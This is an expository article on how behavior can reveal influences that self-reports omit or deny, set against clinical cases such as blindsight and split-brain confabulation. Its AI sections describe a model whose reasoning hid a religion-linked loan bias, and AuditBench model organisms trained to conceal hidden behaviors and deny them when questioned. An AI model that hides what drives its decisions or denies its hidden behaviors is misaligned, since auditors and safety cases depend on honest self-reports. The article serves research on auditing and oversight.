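# When a System's Behavior Reveals an Internal Influence Its Self-Report Denies

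## What it means for behavior to contradict a self-report

A self-report is what a person or an AI model says about its own states, reasons or dispositions, unprompted or in answer to a question. Both people and AI models sometimes act on something that their self-reports leave out or deny. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from Anthropic, was given two versions of a loan application that differed only in one sentence about the applicant's religion. The model rejected one version and approved the other, but its written reasoning never cited religion. It discussed the applicant's debt relative to his income, which it treated as an insurmountable concern when it rejected the application and as outweighed by his creditworthiness when it approved it.

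Showing that behavior contradicts a self-report takes two measurements. The first is to vary one factor, hold the rest fixed, and see whether the output changes. If it does, that factor is an influence. The second is to check what the self-report contains about that factor. Both are needed, because an explanation that never mentions religion is accurate if the model ignores religion, and a decision that shifts with religion shows a bias but not yet a wrong account of one. The behavioral measurement also needs repetition, because a language model picks its words partly at random and might decide the same application differently on a second run. The evidence of influence is that, over 2,500 applications, the model approved minority-religion applicants 3.7 percentage points more often. Psychologists call it a dissociation when behavior carries information that the self-report lacks, or the reverse.

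The loan explanation is an omission, a self-report that does not mention an influence. A denial states that the influence was absent or made no difference ("the applicant's religion played no part"). An omission need not be false, because every explanation leaves out most of what contributed to a decision, and someone has to judge whether the missing factor should have been included. A denial is a claim that an experiment can refute. Arcuschin and colleagues count a dismissal such as "not a factor" as a mention, so their figures concern omissions only, and a model that openly denied every influence would pass their test.

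Confabulation is a false explanation given in place of the real cause, without intent to deceive. Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, illustrates the clinical use of the word with Henry, whose memory is impaired by frontal brain damage. Henry says he has been married for four months, when it has been thirty years. Asked how he then has four children, he answers, falsely, that they are adopted. He is not lying, because he believes what he says. Bortolotti prefers to define confabulation by its lack of grounding in evidence, since a person without access to the evidence can still be right by accident. That seems right as philosophy, but an experimenter can check whether an explanation is false, so the narrower definition, which requires falsehood, is more practical.

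It is hard to settle whether the loan model confabulated. Bortolotti imagines a company director who hires Tim over Arya out of bias but cites his confidence and experience, although Arya matched him on both. The director may be confabulating, but she may also sincerely believe that Tim has more experience and have chosen him on that false belief. Or she may have taken the question as a request to justify the choice, in which case she made no claim about its causes. The same alternatives apply to the loan model. The sentence about religion may have changed how heavily the debt weighed, so that "debt" correctly names the last step but leaves out what came before it. Or the model's explanation may be a justification, like one a loan officer writes for the file. On either reading, the explanation still omits the influence of the sentence about religion, but it is doubtful that the model confabulated.

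### What a report can miss

A self-report can miss the presence of some content, its effect on the output, or how it had that effect. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) similarly distinguishes people who are unaware of a stimulus, people who are unaware of their own response, and people who are unaware that the stimulus affected them. Patients with blindsight respond to objects they say they cannot see, so their reports miss the objects' presence. The loan explanation misses the effect of the applicant's religion, and it would still do so if the model had copied the religion into a summary of the file and then reasoned only about debt.

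People are so often unable to say how they reached an answer that it hardly seems like a failure. In an example Nisbett and Wilson borrow from the psychologist George Miller, people can give their mother's maiden name at once, but if asked how they came up with it, they can usually say only that it just came to them. Lindsey (2026) notes in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that language models can also misdescribe the internal steps they use to do a calculation.

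Success at one of these does not guarantee success at the next. A model that correctly names a concept researchers planted in it has reported that the concept is present, but it may not be able to say how the concept affected its answers, which is usually more important to an auditor.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a long list of numbers, which a series of layers reads and updates in turn. At the start, the numbers encode little more than which token it is. After the last layer, the model uses them to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the program picks the next token from those scores. The program then adds that token to the text and repeats the computation.

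A model's activations are the numbers inside it at a given moment, and researchers can read and change them. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers asked Claude to think silently of a sport and then name it. Just before Claude answered "soccer," its activations already contained a pattern for "soccer." That pattern might have been a by-product of a choice made elsewhere in the network, so the researchers replaced it with an equally strong rugby pattern. Claude then answered that it had been thinking of rugby. Concept injection is a related method in which researchers add a concept's activation pattern to a model's processing and observe what the model then does and reports.

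A tool called the Jacobian lens found the soccer pattern. For each word in the vocabulary, it finds the activation pattern that, averaged over many contexts, makes the model more likely to produce that word now or later. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the technical paper behind the example, uses the name J-space for the part of the activations that the lens picks out, which is ready to be put into words.

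Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, is output that the model generates token by token, like the answer itself, and not a recording of the computation. The model reads the trace as it continues writing, so the trace may help produce the answer, but it can still leave out something that shaped the result. A trace that gives reasons is therefore a self-report, open to the same errors as an explanation given afterwards.

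Training shapes a model's self-reports. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text, much of it written by people describing their own minds. Lindsey points out that it therefore learns how introspection sounds, whether or not it can introspect. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant and changes its self-reports again. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes an experiment in which Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, was told that a thought might have been injected and asked whether it detected one. The version without post-training claimed a detection about 40 percent of the time with an injection and 42 percent without one, so its "yes" carried no information about whether a thought had been injected. The post-trained version gave no false alarms and, at a moderate injection strength, detected 10.8 percent of the real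 injections.

### Four explanations of a gap

If both measurements are sound and the report still misses the influence, one possible explanation is that the process that produces the report has no access to the influence. Anthropic estimates that the J-space makes up less than 10 percent of Claude's internal activity and can hold only dozens of concepts at once, so a great deal of Claude's processing may never be available for report. In one test, researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in Claude's J-space while it read a Spanish passage. Claude said the language was French when asked to name it, but wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. Whatever kept the writing in Spanish was not available to the process that named the language.

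A system can also withhold information, answering "no" even though the information reached the reporting process. Psychologists separate sensitivity, which is how well a response distinguishes cases where something is present from cases where it is absent, from the response criterion, which is how much evidence it takes to produce a "yes." A witness who will identify a suspect only when certain may have seen just as much as a bolder witness. In a model, a trained habit of disclaiming inner states could act like a very strict criterion. *Mechanisms* reports that removing the activation pattern that drives refusals raised detection of injected thoughts from 10.8 to 63.8 percent and false alarms from zero to 7.3 percent. A looser criterion would raise both. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found something similar inside another open model, which by default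 answered "no" whether or not they had planted a concept earlier in the conversation. After an injection, a readout of the model's later layers leaned strongly towards "yes," but the signal faded in the last two or three layers before the output, for reasons the readout doesn't show.

A report can also be a reconstruction, a plausible story built from general knowledge. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that when people are asked for their reasons, they often name whatever fits their theory of what usually causes such behavior. Debt, for example, is a plausible reason for refusing a loan. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini for a poem about elephants and an account of how it wrote it. The account included the claim that it had "read the poem aloud several times," which Gemini had no means of doing. The most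 likely source of this claim is the many human accounts of writing in its training data.

Reconstruction also produces true reports whenever the usual cause is the actual one, so accuracy is weak evidence that a system has access to its internal states. Lindsey therefore also asks for grounding, which means that the description would have changed if the internal state had been different. A model that describes itself as a transformer, the standard design for language models, is accurate, but it may only be repeating what it learned in training.

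Researchers disagree about how much more a self-report must show to count as introspection. Comșa and Shanahan had Gemini estimate its own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its choice of words is. At a low setting it answered correctly, reasoning from how consistent its replies had been. They accept this as a minimal form of introspection, because the setting affected the text, which in turn affected the report. Lindsey would not, because the model relied on its own output. An outsider reading the same replies could have made the same guess, so the model didn't show privileged access, which is knowledge of its own states that an observer with the same inputs and outputs could not have. A stricter test, which *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) attributes to Song and colleagues, requires the model to be more reliable than any method available to a third party that takes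 no more computation. The stricter definitions are the useful ones for auditing, because a self-report that anyone could have worked out from the transcript gives an auditor no new information.

The remaining explanation is that the model represents a statement as false and makes it anyway, which in a person would be lying. A false answer is not enough to show this in a model, and neither is finding the true answer in its activations, because a network can contain information that its reporting process does not treat as true. Researchers study concealment with model organisms, which are models they deliberately train to have a known trait so that they can test methods for finding it. *AuditBench* (2026) is a collection of such models with hidden behaviors, trained so that they are unlikely to confess when questioned. Even in these models, a low confession rate does not show whether a denial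 is a lie or a response that training has made automatic.

The four can also combine. No access and reconstruction often go together, because the first explains why the truth is missing from a report and the second explains where the replacement words come from. Access comes in degrees. The experiments in *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) put a model into what the paper calls a pain state, which changed its behavior. The state remained decodable at the point where the answer forms, and with training the model could name it without error. Yet no way of asking produced more reports than matched controls did, except for one excess of 2.2 percentage points. The information was present, but whether this is no access or withholding depends on whether the untrained reporting process could use it.

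### Safety cases and audits

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The practice formally entered the British nuclear industry in 1965, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan recount in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and spread to other industries where failures kill people. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety frameworks.

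Such an argument might quote the model because some of the claims it needs are hard to test from outside. A model may have a goal that it has not yet had occasion to act on, or it may behave well because it has recognized a test. Asking takes little effort, and a reliable answer would spare researchers from having to reverse-engineer the network. Feakins and colleagues complain that safety cases for AI tend to rest on developers having looked for problems at deployment and found none, whereas an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development. The complaint is stronger if developers looked partly by asking the model, since under each of the four explanations the model could answer "no" when the problem exists.

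An audit is an examination of a model, by its developer or an outsider, to find out what it does and why. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reserves the term for examinations in which third parties verify a developer's safety and security claims with deep access to non-public information. Most outside assessors have much less access and rely on public information and public products. They can send the model messages and read its replies, so much of the evidence they can get about why it acts as it does is its own account of itself. The investigator in *AuditBench*, itself an AI agent, has about the same access by default. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) observes that developers also rely mainly on self-report when they assess a model's awareness in model cards, the documents they publish about their models, although researchers have known for some time that such reports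 are unreliable.

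## Patients whose behavior shows what they deny

The best-studied cases of behavior contradicting a self-report come from people with brain damage. A patient says she sees nothing, or doesn't recognize a face, but a test shows that the information reached her brain and affects what she does. Most of these tests compare the patient's report with a forced guess, a reaction time or a change in skin conductance. In *Implicit knowledge*, Schacter (1992) distinguishes explicit knowledge, which people are aware of having, from implicit knowledge, which affects how they perform a task without that awareness.

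### Seeing without reporting it

The main route for vision runs from the eye to the primary visual cortex, or V1, at the back of the brain. Damage to V1 on one side leaves a person blind in the opposite half of the visual field. Another route, which evolved earlier, runs from the eye to the midbrain. In the 1960s the psychologist Larry Weiskrantz removed V1 from a rhesus monkey called Helen, who seemed completely blind afterwards. In the essay *Phenomenal consciousness*, his former doctoral student Nicholas Humphrey recalls reasoning that if a frog can see with the older route, Helen might too. He sat with her and offered treats whenever she tried to use her eyes. Within a week she was reaching for a small flashing light, and seven years later she could run around an arena, avoid the obstacles and pick peanuts off the floor, though she couldn't tell anyone whether she saw them.

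D.B. had lost most of V1 on the right side in an operation, and he said he saw nothing in most of the left half of his visual field. *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account* summarizes the tests that Weiskrantz and colleagues published in 1974. The researchers flashed a light in D.B.'s blind area and told him to move his eyes to where he guessed it had been. His eye movements matched the light's position only weakly, but his finger pointing matched it very clearly, especially for larger targets. He could also tell an X from an O, and a horizontal line from a vertical one, well above chance. The researchers would have concluded that very little vision had survived if they had tested only his eye movements, so a weak result on one behavioral measure is poor evidence that the information is missing.

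The visual ability that survives in blindsight is coarse. *Relating Blindsight and AI* (Bensemann, Bao et al., 2021) reviews several limits. D.B.'s accuracy at telling straight-sided triangles from curved-sided ones depended on how strongly the sides curved, and he did rather badly at telling squares from rectangles. Blindsight patients can say which way a single spot moved but not which way a crowd of spots is drifting overall. They can identify an equilateral triangle but can fail to say whether it points up or down. Another much-tested patient, G.Y., located lights accurately in both halves of his visual field and, oddly, responded faster in the blind half.

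A patient who says "I'm blind on that side" may still have glimpsed something on a few of the hundreds of trials in which he had to guess. Weiskrantz therefore added what he called commentary keys, which *A little history goes a long way* counts among his main contributions. After each forced choice, the patient pressed a key to say whether he had seen the stimulus. The patient G.Y. could judge the direction of a moving spot well above chance even on trials where he pressed the key for no awareness.

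Forced guessing is an artificial situation, but the information can also affect behavior when no experimenter insists on an answer. *Unconscious knowledge*, a survey, describes a patient who steered around obstacles while crossing a room, although nobody had asked him to guess where they were. *Behavioral Consequences and Cortical Reorganization in Homonymous Hemianopia* describes how Fayel and colleagues more recently repeated the eye-movement test. The patients' eyes moved towards lights in the blind area, although their verbal reports of whether a light had appeared were no better than chance. Their eye movements started later and fell shorter than those of healthy people, so they had lost more than the ability to report what they saw.

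### Is blindsight just very poor vision?

Critics have long doubted that blindsight is unconscious. Light from the target may scatter inside the eye and reach parts of the retina that still connect to healthy cortex, so that the patient sees a faint glow and uses it. Small islands of V1 that survived the damage could have a similar effect. On either account, the patient has a little conscious vision but is too cautious to call it seeing. Schacter thinks several kinds of evidence count against this explanation, but he also reports that one of Weiskrantz's patients sensed "a definite pinpoint of light" and then, when Weiskrantz pressed him, insisted that it did not look like a light at all.

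Such remarks are common enough that Weiskrantz divided patients into type 1, who report no experience, and type 2, who report something, often a non-visual "feeling." D.B. had such feelings, according to *Seeing without Seeing?* (2008). The paper attributes part of the confusion to the usual question, which allows only a yes or a no. A person with a dim, shapeless impression has to choose one, and "no" is a reasonable choice. When the researchers instead had their own patient, G.R., rate clarity on a graded scale, his accuracy rose and fell with the clarity he reported, and they concluded that his vision was degraded but conscious.

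The philosopher Ian Phillips made the fullest case for this view in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* (2021). He argues that patients do have conscious vision in the blind area, but that it is so poor and so unlike ordinary seeing that they do not acknowledge it. He therefore attributes their denials to a strict response criterion. Matthias Michel and Hakwan Lau replied that this explains some individual studies but not several key findings taken together. They grant that some patients are aware of some stimuli, but think blindsight matters because it impairs awareness much more than the ability to discriminate, even when patients retain some of both.

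Michel and Lau's relative claim seems easier to defend than the original one, because the original requires a complete absence of awareness, which D.B.'s feelings already put in doubt. Either way, "I see nothing" was a bad guide to whether D.B.'s brain had the information. If Phillips is right, blindsight is a case of withholding, while on the traditional view it is a lack of access. Telling these apart requires signal detection analysis and wagering tests, and both methods are much debated.

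The problem of the criterion applies less to a different kind of patient. Schacter describes a woman with visual form agnosia, which makes it difficult to perceive the shapes of nearly all objects. Goodale, Milner and colleagues found that she was severely impaired at judging an object's width, but when she reached to pick it up, the gap between her finger and thumb varied directly with its width. Caution cannot easily explain this, because the researchers asked her to judge a width, not to say whether she saw anything.

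### Recognition without familiarity

People with prosopagnosia cannot recognize familiar faces, sometimes including their spouse's. The cause is usually damage to the occipital and temporal lobes on both sides of the brain. Patients still know people by their voices or names, and *Provoked overt recognition in acquired prosopagnosia* mentions that many learn to rely on cues such as clothes.

Bauer (1984) showed one such patient a familiar face while reading out a series of names, only one of them correct, and measured skin conductance, which rises when arousal makes a person sweat slightly. By Schacter's account, the patient did not recognize the face but responded most strongly to the correct name. Bauer had borrowed the method from lie detection, where examiners call it the guilty knowledge test and treat a large response to the right item as a sign that a suspect is hiding something. This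 patient, as far as anyone could tell, was hiding nothing. The response shows that the brain has linked the name and the face, but not whether the person is lying, holding back or has no access to the link. The evidence against lying is mainly the brain damage and the absence of any motive for pretending not to recognize one's own family.

Tranel and Damasio (1985), in *Knowledge without awareness*, got a similar result without using names. Two patients had frequent, large skin responses to the faces of people they had once known but could no longer recognize, and none to the faces of strangers. Tranel and Damasio suggest that an early step in recognition still takes place but that its result never reaches awareness.

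Reaction times also showed that familiar faces influenced a patient who denied recognizing them. Young, De Haan and their colleagues, whose work Schacter reviews, studied a man who did no better than chance at saying which of two faces was famous. Yet, like healthy people, he was quicker to decide whether two photographs showed the same face when that face was famous. He learned names for familiar faces more slowly when the names were wrong. Seeing a photograph of Prince Charles, whom he did not recognize, made him respond faster to Princess Diana's name. The influence therefore extended to facts about the person, but he still maintained that none of the faces were familiar.

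This result fits a lack of access better than blindsight does. A man with a vague sense of familiarity and a strict criterion should still have done better than chance when forced to choose between a famous face and an unknown one, because he could not answer "neither." Schacter points out an inconsistency in how researchers interpret forced choice. In blindsight they treat success as proof of unconscious knowledge, but in prosopagnosia some of them treat failure as proof that conscious knowledge is missing. By the standard used for faces, D.B. might count as having seen the X because he succeeded at forced choice.

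The skin response and the verbal report can also disagree in the other direction. *Double Dissociation between Overt and Covert Face Recognition* (Tranel, Damasio and Damasio, 1995) describes four patients with damage to the lower middle part of both frontal lobes. They recognized familiar faces normally, but their skin responses did not distinguish those faces from unfamiliar ones. Behavior and bodily responses are therefore not automatically more accurate than self-reports. A researcher who relied on the skin response here would have wrongly concluded that these patients did not know the people they had just identified.

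Young and colleagues also tested a patient with prosopagnosia who showed no sign of covert recognition. The studies establish that recognition without familiarity can happen, but their groups of one, two and four patients are too small to give more than the faintest idea of how often it does.

Neglect is a failure to attend to one side of space, usually the left after damage to the right hemisphere. *Beliefs in Right Hemisphere Syndromes* notes that researchers have found signs of unconscious processing on the neglected side with various tasks and in more than one sensory modality. In a famous example from *Blindsight and Insight in Visuo-Spatial Neglect* (1988), John Marshall and Peter Halligan showed a patient, P.S., two drawings of a house, one above the other. The drawings were identical except that one house had bright red flames coming out of its left side. P.S. said they were the same.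 When asked which house she would prefer to live in, she thought the question silly, but on most trials she picked the one that was not on fire.

P.S.'s choice of the intact house does not by itself show that she unconsciously understood that the other house was burning. She could have made the same choice if she had unconsciously registered only that something was odd about the other house. In a later repetition by Edoardo Bisiach and Maria Luisa Rusconi (1990), some patients consistently preferred the burning house, which suggests that they registered a difference but not what it meant. Whichever house they preferred, patients were wrong to deny a difference, and the natural explanation is that they lacked access to what they had registered. How much they had registered probably varied from patient to patient.

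### Learning without remembering

Amnesia from damage to the inner part of the temporal lobes, or to the diencephalon deep in the brain, leaves perception and intelligence normal but makes it very hard to remember recent experiences. *The Temporal Dynamics Model of Emotional Memory Processing* recounts an old anecdote in which the Swiss psychologist Édouard Claparède hid a pin between his fingers and shook an amnesic patient's hand. Later she was reluctant to shake his hand but had no specific memory of the pinprick. When he asked why, she is supposed to have said that people sometimes hide pins in their hands. If so, she came very close to the truth but stated it as a general fact, without recognizing that it had happened to her.

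Laboratory experiments provide much more reliable evidence. Researchers show a patient a list of ordinary words. Minutes later the patient cannot recall any of them and may deny that there was a list. The researchers then give the first three letters of a word, such as TAB, and ask for whatever word comes to mind. The patient is more likely to say "table" if it was on the list. Warrington and Weiskrantz found early on that amnesic patients show this effect, called priming, as strongly as healthy people do. Later experiments that Schacter reviews found priming for invented words such as "numdy," so the list cannot merely have reactivated words already in memory. They also found that the effect can last for days, weeks or even months. Some severely amnesic patients learned to operate and program a computer, more slowly than other people, and kept the skill for five to nine months with little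 or no memory of the lessons.

Of the clinical findings, this one has the broadest support, and Schacter considers it beyond dispute. It also has the best controls, because comparing words that were on the list with words that were not shows the list's influence. The patient does not report the event at all, and so cannot report its effect on which word came to mind. A lack of access explains this well, and there is little reason to prefer the alternatives.

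In most of these cases, a single system could produce the same results if one test is harder than the other. Recalling a list may be harder than completing a word, in which case any damage to a single memory system would ruin recall first and leave word completion looking normal. Difficulty alone cannot explain the results if other patients show the opposite pattern, passing the supposedly harder test and failing the easier one. Neuropsychologists call this pair of opposite patterns a double dissociation, and the face studies already provide one.

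Bechara, Tranel and colleagues (1995) provide another example in *Double dissociation of conditioning and declarative knowledge*, one that bears more directly on the gap between what people can say and what their bodies do. They used conditioning, in which an unpleasant event repeatedly follows a neutral sight or sound until the sight or sound alone produces a bodily response. They then tested separately whether the patient's body had learned to respond and whether the patient could say which sights or sounds had come with the unpleasant event.

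The study compared three people. The first had damage on both sides of the brain to the amygdala, a structure deep in the temporal lobe that is important for learning about threats. This patient learned the facts but did not acquire the bodily response. The second had damage on both sides to the hippocampus, a neighboring structure needed for conscious memory of events, and acquired the response but not the facts. The third had damage to both structures and acquired neither.

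| Damage, on both sides | Bodily response learned? | Could state the facts? |
|---|---|---|
| Amygdala only | No | Yes |
| Hippocampus only | Yes | No |
| Amygdala and hippocampus | No | No |

Only the hippocampal patient resembles the other cases here, with a body that anticipates something the person cannot describe. The amygdala patient shows that accurate statements can also mislead. This patient correctly stated which stimulus went with the unpleasant event, but whatever produced those statements did not produce the bodily response that normally goes with such knowledge. Someone who heard only the statements would have expected a normal reaction. The third patient makes it unlikely that another part of the brain can readily take over either function, although with only one patient for each pattern of damage, these conclusions depend heavily on how selective the damage was.

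Phelps and LeDoux (2005), in *Contributions of the Amygdala to Emotion Processing*, accept the dissociation and conclude that separate systems store emotional learning. They also caution that brain damage in humans almost always extends to other structures, and that researchers often test patients years after the damage, by which time the brain may have compensated.

Twenty years later, in *The human amygdala in threat learning and extinction*, Meijer, Carpino and colleagues (2026) still call the evidence from patients sparse, so they briefly disturbed the amygdala in healthy people. While focused ultrasound reached the amygdala on both sides, 25 adults learned to distinguish two pictures of snakes, one followed by a mild shock half the time and the other never followed by a shock. Each person also learned another pair of pictures during a sham procedure that had only the sound of the ultrasound.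 With real stimulation, the skin response to the threatening picture built up more slowly in the early trials but caught up by the middle of training, and it faded sooner once the shocks stopped. When the researchers aimed at the hippocampus in 25 other people, learning did not differ significantly from the sham.

This supports the amygdala's part in the dissociation. It provides little evidence about the hippocampus's part, since the researchers chose a region towards the back of the hippocampus as a control because they did not expect it to matter for this kind of learning. After amygdala stimulation, people also overestimated how often the shock had followed the threatening picture compared with the safe one. The effect was modest and only just reached statistical significance, but it suggests that the systems Bechara and colleagues separated, for bodily responses and factual knowledge,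 affect each other in an intact brain.

In healthy people, the two kinds of learning may even occur only together. *I Think, Therefore Eyeblink* describes an experiment in which a puff of air to the eye followed certain pictures, with the connection disguised as part of two interleaved reaction-time tasks. Many participants never noticed the connection and did not learn to blink at the right pictures. When the researchers told people about it, both awareness and blinking increased sharply. Although damage to the hippocampus can leave a person with a learned bodily response but no knowledge of its cause, this does not show that the two are usually separate.

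### Explaining a choice one did not make

The patients so far lacked information but did not invent anything to replace it. D.B. said he was guessing, and an amnesic patient who fails to recall a list will usually say so. Brain damage can evidently cause a lack of access without confabulation. Henry, the man who said he had adopted his four children, also lacked information, but he filled the gap with a false story.

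The famous demonstration comes from a teenager known as P.S. (not the woman with neglect), whose surgeon had treated his epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the thick band of fibers that connects the two halves of the brain. After this operation, a picture flashed on the left reaches only the right hemisphere, and one flashed on the right reaches only the left. In most people only the left hemisphere can speak. In *The Integrated Mind* (1978), Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux describe showing him a chicken claw on the right and a snowy scene on the left, and asking him to pick matching pictures from a set. His right hand chose a chicken and his left hand chose a shovel. When asked why, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

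P.S.'s left hemisphere, which did the talking, had seen the claw but not the snow. It could also see which picture his left hand had picked. The shed was a sensible inference from what it had seen, but P.S. stated it as fact, with no sign of guessing. He lacked access to the reason for his choice and reconstructed one. This case is clearer than that of the company director who hired Tim, because Gazzaniga and LeDoux had chosen what each hemisphere saw and so had independent grounds for thinking that the snow prompted the choice of the shovel. Like the director, P.S. may only have been justifying the choice, and a single exchange cannot easily rule that out. But if he had merely wanted to connect the pictures, and knew he had no idea why his hand had moved, he would probably have said so.

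The usual account assumes that the operation leaves two streams of awareness, one of which speaks for both. Yair Pinto and colleagues challenged this in *Split Brain: Divided Perception but Undivided Consciousness* (2017). They tested two patients who could report that something had appeared, and roughly where, anywhere in the visual field, whether they answered by speaking or with either hand, but who could not compare an object on the left with one on the right. Pinto and colleagues concluded that perception was split but one person was still aware of both sides. Gazzaniga and Lukas Volz replied that the hemispheres have other ways to coordinate. Each has some control over the hand on its own side, connections below the cortex remain, and one hemisphere can pick up cues from movements the other has started.

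The patient's explanation counts as confabulation on either view, because that requires only that the content of the snowy scene did not reach the process that produced the explanation. Even the patients Pinto and colleagues studied could not combine detailed content from both sides. The dispute does make it harder to claim confidently that a second mind in the right hemisphere knew the real reason but could not say it.

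### Denying paralysis

Anosognosia for hemiplegia is an apparent unawareness of being paralyzed on one side of the body. *The neurological implications of metacognition*, a recent review, reports that it affects 10 to 18 percent of patients with one-sided weakness soon after a stroke, typically with damage to the right hemisphere. Some patients say they have moved the paralyzed arm when asked to. *Beliefs in Right Hemisphere Syndromes* reports such claims in about a third of patients when they tried to move one limb and about half when they tried to move both. The same review describes patients who deny the paralysis but avoid tasks that require the paralyzed limb.

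Patients could avoid a task by chance or because they are tired, so Fotopoulou, Pernigo and colleagues (2010) looked for a measurable effect in *Implicit awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia*. They tested 14 stroke patients with right-hemisphere damage and left-sided paralysis, only some of whom denied the paralysis. The patients heard or read short sentences and had to suppress the word that would automatically complete each one. Some sentences related to the patients' disability, some were unpleasant in other ways, and some were neutral. The patients also rated how relevant each sentence was to them.

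The patients with anosognosia, who denied their paralysis, rated the disability sentences as irrelevant to them, but those sentences slowed them down more than other unpleasant sentences did. This extra slowing was significantly greater than in the patients who knew they were paralyzed. Fotopoulou and colleagues also compared each of the seven patients with anosognosia to that group individually, and six showed the difference. *Implicit Selective Attention* describes a related experiment by Nardone and colleagues (2007), in which words associated with paralysis distracted patients with anosognosia and slowed their responses, while neutral words did not.

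The slowing does not show that these patients knew perfectly well that they were paralyzed, because the comparison patients did know and the sentences slowed them less. It may instead reflect a conflict between some registered sign of the disability and the belief that nothing is wrong. It may also reflect what the patients have picked up since the stroke, for example from doctors and relatives who keep telling them that they are paralyzed. *Implicit Selective Attention* suggests something similar for Nardone's result, attributing the effect to associations learned in daily life. Either way, the theme had an influence that the patients denied in their ratings, but what they implicitly knew about their arm is less clear.

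Fotopoulou and colleagues propose that the information exists in the brain but that the patients cannot turn it into an explicit, personal awareness of their bodies. The damage in their anosognosic patients differed from that in the comparison group mainly by including the front part of the insula, a region folded inside the side of the brain, and deeper structures. In a King's College London statement, Fotopoulou says that such damage seems to stop patients from integrating memories and the emotions attached to them into a stable awareness of themselves. The seventh anosognosic patient, who showed no implicit effect, had more damage to the outer layer of the brain, mostly in the frontal lobe. That would make sense if this patient lacked the information altogether, but a single case cannot confirm it.

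The competing idea is that patients find paralysis too painful to admit and so keep the knowledge out of mind, a motivated withholding that in an extreme version would approach lying. *The neurological implications of metacognition* describes a model that allows for both ideas, in which the brain fails to detect a mismatch between the intended movement and the actual one, and emotional factors may make the failure worse. The mismatch explains the false claims of movement. If the brain still plans the movement but doesn't register that the arm stayed still, "I moved it" is what the patient would ordinarily be right to say. Motive alone does not explain as well why the condition mostly follows damage to the right hemisphere, although patients with left-hemisphere damage often lose speech and are hard to question. The explanation that patients lack access to the failure and reconstruct what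 happened therefore seems to fit better, with motive as a possible addition.

The table gives the closest explanation for each case in which the patient's report missed something.

| Case | Damage | What the patient reports | What the test shows | Closest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blindsight | V1, one side | Seeing nothing, only guessing | Points to lights, tells X from O | No access, or withholding through caution (disputed) |
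| Prosopagnosia | Occipital and temporal lobes | Not knowing the face | Larger skin response to familiar faces | No access |
| Neglect | Right hemisphere | Two houses are the same | Mostly avoids the burning one | No access |
| Amnesia | Inner temporal lobes or diencephalon | No memory of the word list | Completes word beginnings from the list | No access |
| Conditioning | Hippocampus, both sides | Not knowing the facts | Bodily response to the right stimulus | No access |
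| Split brain | Corpus callosum, cut by surgery | Shovel is for the chicken shed | Left hand picks shovel after snow scene | No access plus reconstruction |
| Anosognosia | Right hemisphere, often the insula | Not being paralyzed | Slower on sentences about disability | No access plus reconstruction, possibly with a motive |

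## Healthy people who give the wrong reasons sincerely

People with intact brains also give sincere but wrong reasons for their choices, as the split-brain patient did when he explained why he had picked the shovel. Nisbett and Wilson showed this in a shop, with what looked like a consumer survey. They laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passersby which pair was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining the choice. When the interviewers asked whether position could have had an effect, virtually everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance that suggested they thought the interviewer might be mad.

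The shoppers omitted position from their explanations and denied its influence when asked directly. The ratio shows that position influenced the group, but not which shoppers were influenced. Some would have picked the same pair wherever it lay, so their denials may have been true.

### Shared theories about causes

Nisbett and Wilson found similar errors with other influences. They had 81 students memorize pairs of words such as "ocean-moon" and later asked them to name things such as a detergent. Memorizing the pairs doubled the rate of related answers, such as Tide, from 10 to 20 percent. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave one as a reason for their answer. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it. When the researchers asked directly about the pairs, about a third of the students agreed that the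 words had probably affected them. For some answers, though, many more students claimed this influence than the pairs could have influenced, so a "yes" to the direct question was not good evidence of awareness either.

In another experiment, students watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent and who behaved either warmly or coldly. Most of those who saw the cold version found his accent, appearance and mannerisms irritating, and said these traits made them like him less. The experiment showed that disliking him had made the traits irritating, since only his manner towards students differed between the versions. People also reported influences that did not exist. Students read an extract from a novel, in which a baby drowns, either with or without a description of the baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to the emotional impact, but 86 percent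 of those who read it said it increased the impact.

All these errors fit Nisbett and Wilson's proposal that people reconstruct their reasons from common theories about causes. A man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there may only have asked himself why people enjoy parties, and then checked that the people he most dislikes were not there. If the proposal is right, an outsider with the same theories should give the same reasons.

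Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having women read a long job application from a would-be counselor. They varied five facts, including whether the applicant was attractive, whether she had superb academic credentials and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The participants rated her on four qualities and then estimated how each fact had affected each rating. Observers who had not read the application predicted the effects from one-line descriptions of the facts. The table shows the correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation.

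| Quality rated | Participants' reports compared with real effects | Participants' reports compared with observers' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Likability | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The participants were right about intelligence, where everyone knows that academic credentials count, but the observers did just as well, with a correlation of 0.98. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that an accurate report is evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's. Researchers now use a similar test for privileged access in language models.

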